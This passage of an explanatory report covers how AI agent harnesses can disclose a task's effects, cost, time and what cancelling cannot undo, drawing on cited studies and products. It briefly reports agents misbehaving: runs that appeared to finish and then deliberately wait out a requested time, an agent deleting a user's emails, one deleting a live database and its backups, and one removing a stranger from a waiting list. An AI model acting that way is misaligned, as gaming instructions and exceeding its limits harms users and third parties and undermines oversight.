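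The harness should therefore write the parts that would do harm if they were missing: the target, the amount, the recipient and any fixed rule of the tool. It can look up the order number and find out which items the order contains. The rule that a cancellation covers the whole order never changes, so the developer can store it with the tool. The model can then explain how the step relates to the request, under a label that shows who wrote it. For the shop customer, the result might look like this:

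> Cancels: Your whole pending order (4 items, $86.40). This shop cannot cancel single items.<br>
> Agent's explanation: You asked me to cancel the garden hose, which is part of this order.

The customer still sees the other three items if the model doesn't mention them, and has a good reason to stop if the model's explanation contradicts the first line.

### From "may modify files" to a useful line

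A harness can have all the right information and still waste it on a vague sentence:

> This task may modify files and send messages.

The statement that an agent "may modify files" is true of nearly every task, so it doesn't help users decide about a particular one. "May" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the agent has permission to modify files or that it might do so. Shi and colleagues similarly criticise the tool description "process local files" because the tool might search the files, rename them or delete them.

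For the same task, a specific version separates what the agent is likely to do from what it might do and what the harness prevents:

> Expected: The agent renames up to 43 files in Documents/Invoices, creates one spreadsheet there, totals.xlsx, and sends one email from your address to your accountant, Dana Reyes.<br>
> Possible: If two invoices have the same number, the agent might move one of them to a new subfolder called Duplicates, but it will ask you first.<br>
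> Blocked: The agent can't delete files, edit the invoices, email anyone else or buy anything.

"Expected" is more accurate than "will" because the agent might fail or find that some files already have suitable names. "Blocked", like any other stated limit, is accurate only if the harness enforces it.

When an effect is possible but not certain, users should be told what would trigger it, how far it could go and whether the agent will ask first. The line about duplicates covers all three, unlike "Other files may be affected", and it lets the owner reply that the two invoices are supposed to have the same number. A percentage is useful only if it comes from records of similar tasks, such as "happened in 3 of your last 20 runs". A figure of 15% that the model made up would look more reliable than it is.

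Sometimes the harness doesn't know whether an effect is possible, for example because a tool has no annotations. The disclosure should then admit this, since users could easily take silence as a promise that nothing will happen:

> Unknown: The maker of SalesSync has not declared whether this tool can delete customer records. Assume that it can.

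## How well can cost and time be estimated beforehand?

A harness can't look up what a task will cost, because the cost depends on steps the agent hasn't chosen yet. Agents predict their own costs poorly and usually guess too low. Forecasts based on records of similar runs are a little better at the start and improve once the task is under way. A trial run of the same task helps a lot. None of these methods is accurate enough to replace a cost cap.

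### What the bill consists of

Most model providers charge by the *token*, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. The model reads input tokens and writes output tokens, which include its reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, an output token costs roughly five times as much as an input token, because the model has to write its answer one token at a time.

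Most of the input is repeated text, because on every *turn* (one exchange between the harness and the model) the harness resends the whole conversation, including every file the agent has opened. Providers make this affordable with a *cache*, which stores text the model has already processed. Reading from Anthropic's cache costs about a tenth of the normal input price.

Suppose the conversation about the invoices starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. Each turn adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 300. At an invented price of $5 per million input tokens, and ignoring the surcharge for storing text in the cache, the task would cost:

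| | 10 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| All text the model reads | 190,000 tokens | 580,000 tokens |
| New text, at full price | 28,000 tokens, $0.14 | 48,000 tokens, $0.24 |
| Repeated text, from the cache | 162,000 tokens, $0.08 | 532,000 tokens, $0.27 |
| Text the model writes | 3,000 tokens, $0.08 | 6,000 tokens, $0.15 |
| Total | $0.30 | $0.66 |

Doubling the number of turns triples the amount of reading and more than doubles the bill, even with the cache. If the first turn has *L* input tokens and every later turn adds *g*, then *n* turns use *nL* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. A large file also adds more reading if the agent opens it earlier. A bank statement of 10,000 tokens adds 200,000 tokens of reading if 20 turns follow, but only 10,000 if one does.

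A slow answer from the user can raise the price. For developers who pay by the token, Anthropic's cache expires after five minutes by default. If the user takes six minutes to answer a permission prompt after turn 20, the model has to process the whole conversation again at full price, which costs $0.24 instead of about $0.02.

A failed attempt costs money when it happens and again on every later turn, because the error message stays in the conversation and the model rereads it. Sub-agents, which the main agent starts, each have their own conversation and may reread files the main agent has already opened. Anthropic says teams of agents use about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session when the members work in plan mode. Some tools, such as web search, also charge per request.

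The largest item on the bill depends on the model and its prices. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that rereading cached text was the biggest expense at every stage of Claude Sonnet 4.5's work. Smékal (2026) found in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* that Kimi K3's output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. A harness therefore can't use a rule of thumb from one model to estimate the cost of another.

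Experience with chatbots doesn't help users estimate cost either. The coding tasks that Bai and colleagues studied used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code.

### Why the same task costs more the second time

Bai and colleagues ran each of eight models four times on each of 500 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test for coding agents. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same bug.

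Smékal measured the spread more closely by repeating each of 180 set-ups 15 times, and found that it was typically a factor of 1.34. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the runs of a $1.00 task will cost between $0.75 and $1.34. The most expensive of four such runs would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest. The two studies therefore agree well on ordinary variation, though differences as large as the factor of 30 do occur in rare cases.

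These differences arise because an agent chooses each step partly by chance, and each choice affects all later ones. It may open the right file first in one run but read a dozen others on the way in the next, and those files stay in the conversation. Bai and colleagues found that expensive runs involved much more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off as cost increased further.

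A person's estimate of a task's difficulty helps only a little in predicting its cost. Of the bugs that experts thought a programmer could fix within 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour.

Users have some influence over the cost. When Smékal cut a full description of a task down to a short user story, the average cost rose by 29.7%, with increases from 13% to 115% across five tasks. Setting the model's reasoning effort to the maximum raised the typical cost from $0.12 to $0.56 per run. But changing the length of the description did not make the cost more predictable from one run to the next.

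### Asking the agent

The agent seems well placed to estimate its own costs, since it can inspect the files and identify its available tools. Bai and colleagues tested this on the same 500 bugs by having each agent estimate its token use instead of fixing the bug. Each agent could explore the project and run commands, and received one worked example and instructions to break the work into stages.

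The study measured accuracy by correlation, which is 1 when the estimates rise and fall exactly with the real figures and 0 when there is no such relationship. The best result was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates of its output, which accounts for only about 15% of the variation between tasks. All eight models' estimates were also too low, especially for input, which is harder to foresee because it grows with every turn.

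The estimates also cost money. GPT-5.2's predictions cost less than 6% as much as the task itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost 32%. Predictions from the older Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the work and weren't the most accurate, so a user would be better off running the task. The estimates might still be useful for warning users about unusually expensive tasks, as the researchers suggest, but they are too rough to serve as a quote.

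A range would convey uncertainty better than a single figure if the agent knew how wide to make it. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded complete runs by five models, then replayed them and asked the same model at each turn how many more tokens it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. On coding tasks that succeeded, *coverage*, the share of cases in which the true cost fell inside the range, was between 6.5% and 44.3%. The models underestimated more often than they overestimated in all four types of task, one of which involved managing a simulated warehouse's money and stock.

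The researchers also trained a small model to give ranges for a puzzle game. Its narrow ranges contained the true figure only 26% of the time. Its very wide ranges contained it more than 90% of the time, but their midpoints were typically off by 170%.

### Learning from other runs

Another approach predicts cost from records of earlier runs, without asking the model for an estimate. Smékal ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five SWE-bench tasks, with 12 descriptions of each task and three levels of thinking effort. He used four of the tasks to fit a simple formula for how much each combination of description and effort usually adds to the cost. He then used the formula to predict the cost of the fifth task, with or without data from trial runs of that task.

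| Trial runs of the new task | Cost of the trials | Median error | Multiplier for 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 161% | Not given |
| 1 | $0.11 | 36% | 1.9 |
| 3 | $0.34 | 29% | 1.8 |
| 10 | $1.13 | 25% | 1.7 |

The last column gives the number a user would have to multiply the prediction by for the true cost to stay within the budget in 90% of cases. After one trial run, this number is 1.9, so a forecast of $0.70 would need a budget of $1.33. Each case is a combination of description and effort, so a single unlucky run could still exceed the budget.

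The first trial run improves the estimate by far the most because it shows whether the new task is generally cheap or expensive. Repeating the same set-up adds little because it can't correct the formula's assumption that a shorter description or more thinking affects every task in the same way.

A trial run has to do the task to produce an estimate. Kimi K3 solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so someone who needed one bug fixed would usually have the fix before getting the estimate. A trial is most useful for recurring work, such as filing new invoices every night, or for deciding whether to pay for more thinking. The study covered only five tasks and one model, so it is unclear whether 36% is typical of other work.

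*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) used far more data: 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six models. Its forecaster is a set of small statistical models trained on these runs, so it doesn't need to query a language model. Before the task starts, it predicts the total. When a turn begins, it predicts the cost of that turn, then revises the figure while the model is writing. After each turn, it predicts how much the rest of the task will use.

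The two forecasts for a single turn are very accurate. For GPT-5.4 on coding tasks, the average error was 64.5 tokens when the turn began and 38.9 while the model was writing. But the harness already knows the length of the input by then, and users want to know about the whole task. The other two forecasts deal with that:

| GPT-5.4 | Before the start | After each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on coding tasks: TokenCast | 144,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens |
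| The agent's own forecast | 152,000 tokens | 126,000 tokens |
| Always quoting the median of past tasks | 179,000 tokens | 130,000 tokens |
| Coverage of 90% ranges, four types of task: TokenCast | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| The agent's own ranges | 52.7% | 77.0% |

A median coding run used about 245,000 to 315,000 tokens, depending on the harness, so an error of 144,000 tokens is large. That error is only 20% smaller than the error from quoting the median of past tasks, which any provider could easily do. On average across all models and types of task, TokenCast's estimates were slightly worse than those of the best competing method before the start, but 27.8% better after each turn.

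The harness should keep updating the estimate during the task. By the fifth turn, for example, the run may have shown that the invoices are scans and that the agent has to read each one twice. The user sees the disclosure before any of this is known, but it can state that the harness will tell them if the forecast rises above the original range. TokenCast updated its estimate after every turn, which took a total of 33 milliseconds per run.

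Forecasters of this kind need examples of the type of task they are forecasting. When Ouyang and colleagues tested theirs with no examples of a task type, its mid-task errors were 47% larger than those of the agent's own forecasts. With 20 examples, its errors were 15% smaller than the agent's.

### Estimating the time

There is much less evidence on time than on tokens. A model can't observe its own speed, which depends on the hardware and how busy the servers are. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, points out that the same 200 tokens of code might take four seconds on one machine and 20 on another. In that study, GPT-5's median estimate for 68 short tasks was about six times too high. On six longer tasks with tools, estimates were off by a factor of five to ten.

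Newer models' estimates are better but still unreliable. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take, then timed separate runs with no time limit. The tasks included coding, office work on a computer and research. The typical error was a factor of 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An error of 2.6 means that a task forecast to take 15 minutes would typically take about six or 39 minutes. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three models, but their median runs took 13, 10 and six minutes respectively.

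Most of these time forecasts were too high, whereas the token forecasts were too low. The studies used different models and tasks, so this contrast may not hold for any single agent, but it would still be risky to derive a cost from a model's time estimate, or the reverse. Neither time study asked for a range, and each agent in *AgentTime* did each task only once without a limit, so there is little evidence about how much the time varies between runs. The timed runs also didn't include waiting for a person to answer a permission prompt, which can easily take longer than the work.

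Telling an agent how long to work doesn't reliably limit the time either. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set time, GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of it in 63% of runs, and Fable 5.1 in 4%. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs they reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then deliberately wait for the time to pass. The harness needs its own timer, and it can estimate the duration from how long similar tasks have taken recently.

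### From past runs to a line on the screen

For the invoice task, a provider could work out the cost line as follows. All the figures are invented.

1. It collects the final costs of 100 earlier tasks that tidied a folder of similar size with the same model. It includes the runs that failed, because users paid for those too.
2. It sorts them from cheapest to most expensive. The middle of the list is $0.70, the fifth cost is $0.40 and the 95th is $1.20. The first draft of the range is therefore $0.40 to $1.20, with an intended coverage of 90%.
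3. It checks this range against 50 other runs. Only 41 fall inside, so the coverage is 82%. The other nine all cost more than $1.20.
4. It raises the upper end until 45 of the 50 runs fit, which happens at $1.45.
5. It checks the new range on another set of runs, since it has adjusted the range to fit these 50.
6. It sets the cap. Two of the 50 runs cost more than $2.00, so a cap of $2.00 would have stopped about one task in 25.

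TokenCast's ranges go through a similar correction on tasks set aside for the purpose. The provider can treat time in the same way, and the user would then see:

> Similar tasks usually cost about $0.70 and take about 8 minutes. Nine in ten cost $0.40 to $1.45 and took 4 to 18 minutes. This task stops at $2.00 or 30 minutes, even if it is unfinished. About 1 in 25 similar tasks needed more.

The most important part of an estimate is the share of tasks that fall within its range, such as "nine in ten". Anthropic says that a cloud review "typically" costs $5 to $25, but users can't tell whether that applies to half of all reviews or to 95% of them.

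Fifty runs are only enough for a rough check. A range with a true coverage of 90% could easily contain the results of 42 of them or 48. The provider should also check large tasks separately, because they cost the most and a range can be right for 90% of all tasks but still be wrong for most of the large ones.

High coverage alone doesn't make estimates useful, since a range from $0 to $1,000 would contain nearly every bill. Lin and colleagues therefore also score a range by its width. A range that misses the true cost scores 0, and one that contains it scores 1 minus the ratio of its width to the true cost, with a minimum of 0. If the task costs $1.00, a range from $0.40 to $1.20 scores 0.2, while a range from $0.90 to $1.10 scores 0.8.

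Past cost figures also go out of date. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put the average cost of Claude Code at $6 per developer per day, with daily costs below $12 for 90% of users. By August 2026, Anthropic gave an average of about $13 per developer per active day for businesses, with costs below $30 for 90% of users. A daily budget of $12 per developer, enough for 90% of users in mid-2025, would no longer have covered the average cost.

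### When the task reaches the cap

If the invoice agent reaches its cap of $2.00 after renaming 30 files, the owner has 13 files with old names, no spreadsheet and no email. The amounts the agent has already read may exist only in the conversation. Products deal with this in different ways:

- GitHub's coding agent Copilot requires a decision from the user before it continues, according to GitHub's *Configure a session limit*.
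- An agent built with Docker's software stops for good. To allow more spending, the user has to edit the settings file.
- In Anthropic's service for running agents, developers can set a budget only when they create the session. The service then reports whether the agent finished or reached the budget.

Asking the user whether to continue is better while they are present, but overnight it is safer to stop the task outright. In either case, the harness should mark the result as unfinished. A user who wants to continue should do so soon, because once the cache expires, the whole conversation is charged at full price again.

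The agent can prepare for the stop if it is told about it in advance. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows the model a running countdown of its tokens. The model then tries to finish gracefully, for example by summarising what it has found. This budget is only advisory, so it doesn't replace the cap. A harness could give the agent a token budget worth about $1.70 and stop it at $2.00, so that the agent has a chance to save the 30 amounts before the cutoff.

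The cap itself may be inexact. Two users tested Claude Code's spending limit by asking for long essays. Ozmen set a limit of $0.05 and paid $0.152, because Claude Code checked the total only after the model finished its turn. The blogger LinuxJedi set $0.01 and paid about $0.08. These are single tests with tiny limits, and one expensive turn matters less when the cap is $2.00. Still, "stops after the step that passes $2.00" would be more accurate than "stops at $2.00". Claude Code also calculates the amounts on the user's computer from list prices, and Anthropic warns developers not to bill customers based on these figures.

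A cap that is too low can cost more than it saves. Smékal at first stopped every run after 60 turns, which cut off 112 of them. With a limit of 120 turns, 108 of those completed successfully. At the lower limit, a customer would have paid for 108 failed runs that would have succeeded with more turns.

Agents themselves are slow to detect that a task is hopeless. In the study by Lin and colleagues, models in runs that eventually failed still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the tokens. Their warnings were rare but useful. Stopping as soon as a model declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The harness could pass such a warning on to the user, who may prefer to stop at $1.10 than to learn at $2.00 that the task has failed.

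### Why quotes may come out too low

Even honest quotes can be too low. Models underestimate their own token use, and a provider that leaves failed runs out of its records will underestimate too. A correct "typical" cost can also mislead. If 90 of 100 runs cost $0.70 and the other ten cost $4.00, the typical cost is $0.70, but customers pay $1.03 on average.

A provider that charges by the token also has a reason not to correct these errors. More people press Start when the estimate is low, and they pay even if the run fails. Many users who have spent $2.00 and have a half-renamed folder will agree to spend another dollar to finish the job. If one company quotes $0.40 to $1.45 and a competitor quotes "about $0.50" for the same work, the more careful company looks more expensive.

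This is an argument about incentives, and there is no direct evidence that providers deliberately quote low. They also have reasons to be careful, since customers who get unexpected bills may leave. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee loses money on long runs, so it may prefer to set caps too low.

Customers could compare providers' estimates if each provider published how often the actual figures fell within its estimated ranges and how wide those ranges were on average, with failed runs included. A fixed price per task would go further, because the provider would then pay for its own estimation errors. Bai and colleagues expect charging by use to remain the most practical option until forecasts improve. But a provider running thousands of tasks a day can absorb the errors more easily than a user running one, because high and low estimates largely cancel out unless nearly all of them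 are too low.

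## What can cancelling not undo?

Pressing Stop should keep an agent from starting new steps, but it may not interrupt the step in progress. It also doesn't recall a sent email, refund a purchase or restore the old names of 30 renamed invoices. Users who know this before the task starts can plan for it, for instance by asking the agent to leave a risky step until last.

### Four things a user may expect from Stop

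| What the user may expect | What it depends on | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| No new steps start | The harness refuses further tool calls | The agent doesn't rename the 31st invoice |
| The current step stops | The tool or outside service reacts in time | The mail server drops an email it has just received |
| Earlier changes disappear | The harness has a saved copy or an opposite action for each change | The 30 renamed invoices get their old names back |
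| The money comes back | Whoever received it agrees to a refund | The AI company refunds the $0.90 spent so far |

The harness fully controls only whether new steps start. It doesn't control the accountant's mail server or a hotel's refund policy, and it can restore the invoices' original names only if it has recorded them. An agent can therefore stop instantly and leave everything it has done in place. OpenAI's shutdown timer also only prevents further actions.

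Interrupting a step can cause damage. To move a file to another drive, a computer copies it and then deletes the original. If the harness kills the command halfway through, the user may be left with one complete file and one broken one. Letting a short step finish is often safer.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a research prototype for agents that click through ordinary apps. TaskVM pauses between steps. The model may be writing its next action when the user pauses and changes the task, so TaskVM numbers each stretch of work, raises the number after such a change and discards any action that arrives with an old number. It passed all 36 tests of whether it halted when told to. The researchers point out that halting doesn't reverse actions TaskVM has already sent to an app.

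Cancelling usually doesn't refund the money already spent on running the agent. Claude Code's cloud review, for example, charges for the part that ran before you cancelled. Undoing the work can add to the bill, because the agent makes more tool calls to reverse its changes.

### From database sagas to agents

A bank transfer takes money out of one account and puts it into another. A database can treat both changes as one *transaction*, so that if the second fails, the first doesn't take effect either. To keep other users from seeing or changing half-finished work, the database may lock the records until the transaction ends. A lock of a few milliseconds is fine, but a transaction that lasted an hour could block everyone else who needs those records.

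In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a *saga*, a series of short transactions that take effect one at a time. The programmer writes a compensating transaction for each one in advance. If step 4 fails, the system runs the compensations for steps 3, 2 and 1, in that order. This doesn't always restore the original situation, because other people may have reacted in the meantime. An airline can cancel a reservation and free the seat, but a customer who saw "sold out" may already have flown with a competitor.

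An agent's task resembles a saga because each tool call takes effect immediately, but often nobody has written the compensations. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes based on this older work:

| Class | Meaning | Examples from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action changes nothing in the outside world | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, then deleting it |
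| Compensable | Another action makes the result acceptable | Cancelling a ticket for a fee |
| Irreversible | Nothing can offset it at a reasonable cost | Deleting the only copy of some data |

Pressing Stop doesn't bring back text that has already gone to the company that runs the model. Zhai and colleagues say that actions in the idempotent class never need undoing, which is true of their effect on files on the disk but not of their effect on privacy.

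The paper's main claim is that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility". The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. A better model can't unsend an email or reverse a settled payment, so only better tools or a better order of steps can help. In the invoice task, the agent should send the email last, so that the owner can stop at any earlier step without having told the accountant anything.

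Zhai and colleagues also propose a *reversibility ratio*, the share of an agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible. The harness can calculate it before the task starts. If all of the invoice agent's six tools qualify except the email tool, the ratio is 5/6, or 83%. But the ratio is the same whether the agent sends one email or 400, so users would learn more from a list of the irreversible actions.

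### The same action can belong to different classes

Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the user can send a correction. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and gives external side effects a reversibility score of zero. Either view can be right, depending on the email. A second email largely solves the problem if the agent tells the accountant the wrong total, but it can't undo the disclosure if the agent attaches the owner's medical letter. The warning "A sent email cannot be recalled" is true in both cases, and the harness can show it without judging the email's contents.

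An action's reversibility can also change with time. A hotel may refund a booking in full until Friday and not at all on Saturday. Kang and colleagues have a separate tier for actions that are reversible only while some condition holds. For these, a disclosure should give the deadline, such as "free to cancel until Friday at 18:00".

POLAR, a system by Kang and colleagues, scores a series of actions by its least reversible step, so one irreversible step makes the whole score zero. This is sensible for a warning, but Kang and colleagues also used the scores to block actions. They tested six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Blocking improved the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business, compared with no safeguard. It helped weaker models with airline bookings but often lowered scores for stronger models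 and on shop tasks. Task scores don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, but they do suggest that banning every irreversible step would make agents much less useful, and that it is often better to warn the user and let them decide.

### What a rollback dialog can show

A *rollback* returns a task to an earlier state as far as possible. When a user asks for one in TaskVM, a dialog shows which completed steps the rollback would restore or repeat and marks the effects that TaskVM can't offset automatically. TaskVM can untick a box or send a cancellation notice after a mistaken message. It locks and labels irreversible items, such as a completed payment.

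In automated tests, TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Two ordinary agents failed in every trial (three for one, five for the other) because they had no restore command. These are too few trials to give a reliable success rate.

Yang and colleagues also asked 37 people to compare TaskVM with a chat interface. Participants felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM and trusted it more, although both interfaces showed replays of recorded runs with the same outcomes. The study therefore measured confidence and did not test whether people recovered more data. That confidence would be harmful if the dialog overstated what the software could restore.

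Rollback is rare even in research. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27 of them, about 6%, offered any way to roll back decisions based on that information, while 269 dealt with retrieving it. None of those 27 reported how often recovery worked or what it cost. The researchers searched specifically for work on rollback, so they probably didn't overlook it, but they call their counts rough estimates. The collection includes surveys and benchmarks, so the 6% isn't the share of products with an undo function.

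### After the user presses Stop

Suppose the invoice agent sends its email through an MCP server, and the owner presses Stop half a second after the harness passes on the request. The email may already have gone by the time the cancellation reaches the server.

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) sets the rules for this race. A server should stop working on a cancelled request, but it may ignore the cancellation if it has already finished or can't stop. After a cancellation, the server should not send a response, and the harness should ignore any that still arrives. This keeps the software simple, but the user may not learn that the email was sent, because the ignored response may be the only confirmation.

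Some cancellations happen without anyone pressing Stop. When the harness and server connect over the web, the server must treat a lost connection as a cancellation. If the owner's Wi-Fi fails at 09:31:04, the same race begins, and the owner may not know whether to send the email again.

Stopping also depends on how the developer wrote the tool. Model Context Protocol's official library for the Ruby programming language doesn't force a tool to end, so the tool has to check whether someone has cancelled its work. A tool that checks after every file could stop between two invoices, while one that never checks will finish all 43.

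MCP has separate rules for jobs that continue in the background. In Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, cancellation is "cooperative", so the server has to acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the job, which may still end as "completed". The harness is allowed to delete its record of the job as soon as it requests cancellation, so it may never receive the job's final status. It would be safer for the harness to keep the record and continue checking until the job has ended.

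Agents can also pass work to other agents, for example through the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. The documentation of one A2A library, pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, warns that cancelling may fail because the task has already finished or doesn't support it. The A2A specification, in a copy published by General Intelligence Systems, defines an error for tasks that can't be cancelled. According to Google Cloud's reference page *Method*, a user who cancels a task should expect no more updates if the agent supports cancellation. But a lack of updates doesn't prove that the other agent has undone anything, or that every service it contacted has stopped.

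Neither protocol can recall an order that a shop has already accepted. The harness therefore has to check what happened, for example by looking in the Sent folder or asking the shop for the order's status. MCP recommends that apps show when a user has *requested* a cancellation, which is a more accurate word than "cancelled". The screen could first say "Stopping" and then report the result:

> Stopped. The email to your accountant had already been sent. 13 invoices still have their old names.

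### What Claude Code's checkpoints leave out

Claude Code creates a *checkpoint*, a saved state of the files it is tracking, before each request from the user. The `/rewind` command can return to one of these points. Anthropic lists several changes that it doesn't restore:

| Change | Does rewinding restore it? |
|---|---|
| Edits Claude made with its own file tools | Yes, in most cases |
| Changes made by terminal commands | No |
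| Edits by sub-agents | Usually not |
| The user's own edits, or edits from another session | Usually not, unless they affect the same files |
| Files that are links | No; Claude Code reports how many it skipped |

An agent might well rename the 43 invoices with a terminal command because that is quickest. Rewinding would then restore none of the names. If Claude Code hasn't recorded any edits since the checkpoint, the rewind menu doesn't offer to restore files. The owner would discover this only after the agent had renamed the invoices. It would be safer for the harness to save the old names before the task and use them for an Undo button.

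If the owner asks for the whole task in one message, Claude Code makes one checkpoint before it starts and none between the steps, so the owner also can't use checkpoints to keep the first 20 new names and undo the rest. By default, Claude Code deletes a session's saved copies about 30 days after making the last one, so someone who discovers a mistake while preparing the annual accounts may be too late to undo it. Anthropic recommends also using Git to keep a permanent history.

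Users can also rewind the conversation and keep the current files. This is useful for trying another approach, but it removes the agent's memory of steps whose effects remain. If the user rewinds to before the agent emailed the accountant, the agent may send the email again.

### The inbox that Summer Yue couldn't save

Yue's failed attempts to stop OpenClaw by phone show how much the wording of a stop command matters. According to PC Gamer, Yue's screenshots show that Yue first wrote "do not do that", then sent several variations on "stop", but never the word on its own. Someone replied on X that "stop" alone would have ended the run, and that Yue would have had to repeat it if several tasks were waiting.

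If that is correct, OpenClaw had a stop command, but a slightly different message didn't trigger it. Users shouldn't have to guess the right wording while an agent deletes their emails. A button that sends the stop signal directly to the harness is much safer, and it has to work on the phone if users can start or follow tasks there. If a product relies on a command, the disclosure should give the exact word.

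Yue called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). The same workflow had worked on a small test inbox for weeks, but the much larger real inbox triggered the compaction that lost the instruction to wait, so the successful trial didn't show what would happen with more data.

These reports all rely on Yue's own posts, and PC Gamer mentions that the incident may not have been real. Whether Yue could recover the emails depends on the command the agent used. Gmail normally keeps deleted emails in the bin for 30 days, but software with enough access can permanently delete them immediately.

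Even a perfect stop button can be too slow. In 60 of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues analysed, people had no real chance to intervene in time. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The backups would have been useful only if the agent hadn't been able to delete them too. In 42 incidents, an attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed, and in 42, people had no effective way to repair the result. (Some incidents belong to more than one group.)

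Other people can also lose something that the user can't give back. While exploring a booking system, one agent removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. The stranger had never used the agent and had no way to stop it.

### A ten-step task stopped at step seven

Suppose the business owner asks an agent to arrange a staff workshop for 14 January. The agent may spend up to $900 on bookings and $2 on its own running costs. It takes these steps:

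1. It reads the staff calendar and the notes from last year's workshop.
2. It creates a folder with a draft agenda.
3. It moves two meetings in the shared calendar, and the calendar program notifies the participants.
4. It books a room for $300. Cancelling costs $45.
5. It pays a speaker's non-refundable deposit of $120.
6. It emails invitations to eight employees.
7. It orders lunch for $160. The caterer gives full refunds until 17:00 that day.
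8. It buys train tickets for $240.
9. It announces the workshop on the company's website.
10. It sends the speaker the final programme.

During step 7, the owner remembers that everyone will be at a trade fair on 14 January and presses Stop. The harness has just sent the lunch order, and the caterer accepts it before the cancellation arrives.

| Result | Steps | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 8, 9 and 10 | The agent buys no train tickets, publishes nothing and doesn't send the programme |
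| Can be restored | 2 and 3 | The owner can delete the folder and move the meetings back |
| Can only be offset | 3, 4, 6 and 7 | The participants and employees need a correction, and the owner can cancel the room and lunch |
| Permanent | 1 and 5 | The AI company has received the text the agent read, and the speaker keeps the deposit |
| Spent | 4, 5 and 7, plus $0.90 in running costs | $300 + $120 + $160 + $0.90 = $580.90 |

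If the owner cancels the room and the lunch in time, the company gets back $255 and $160 and loses $165.90. If the owner assumes that Stop cancelled both bookings, the company pays the full $580.90 for a room and lunches it won't use. Missing the refund deadline costs the company $415, so the harness should show the deadline as soon as the agent stops.

The agent shouldn't start cancelling bookings by itself, though. The owner might want to keep the room for another event or ask the speaker to apply the deposit to a new date. Cancelling the room also costs $45, so it needs the owner's approval as much as the booking did.

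Changing a task can waste less work than abandoning it. Suppose the date is fine but the invitations give the wrong starting time. Zhai and colleagues propose finding the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new request and redoing the work from there. The agent would keep the room and the speaker, correct the invitations, and cancel and reorder the lunch. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this method produced results about as good as starting over and discarded about one fifteenth as many completed steps.

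### The two sentences before the start

Before the workshop task starts, the harness can show the owner that the agent can send emails and make bookings, that either could be under way when the owner presses Stop, and how much the agent may spend. It can't show which step will be under way at that point. It also can't show the caterer's deadline or the $45 fee, because the agent hasn't chosen a caterer or a room yet.

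The lunch order shows that the user needs a warning about the current step, and the room shows that they need to know nothing happens automatically afterwards. The invitations and the deposit account for the rest of the message:

> If you press Stop, the agent will not start any new steps, but an email, booking or payment already under way may still go through. Earlier steps stay in place until you undo them. You cannot recall sent emails, and you may not get back what the agent has already spent, up to $900 on bookings and $2 on running costs.

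The promise that no new step will begin after cancellation is true only if the harness controls everything working on the task. If the agent passes the travel bookings to another company's agent, the disclosure has to include a warning that the other agent may continue. The exact refund terms belong in a permission prompt just before each payment, such as "Pay the speaker $120? This deposit is non-refundable." By then the harness can look them up, and the owner can still say no.

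## How much should be shown, and when, for users to decide well?

Each line added to a disclosure makes the others easier to miss. The first screen should therefore be short and set firm limits, and the harness should ask again only about the few actions whose details aren't known at the start. The experiments behind this advice tested permission prompts, general rules and reviews of finished work, but none tested a disclosure with all five fields.

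### How often do people approve?

*Habituation is* the loss of attention that comes from seeing similar prompts repeatedly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve those 97. To measure attention, researchers have to include requests that users should refuse. The *unsafe approval rate* is the share of harmful requests that users approve, and the *legitimate approval rate* is the share of harmless requests that they approve. Both are necessary, because a user who refused everything would have an unsafe approval rate of zero but get no use from the agent.

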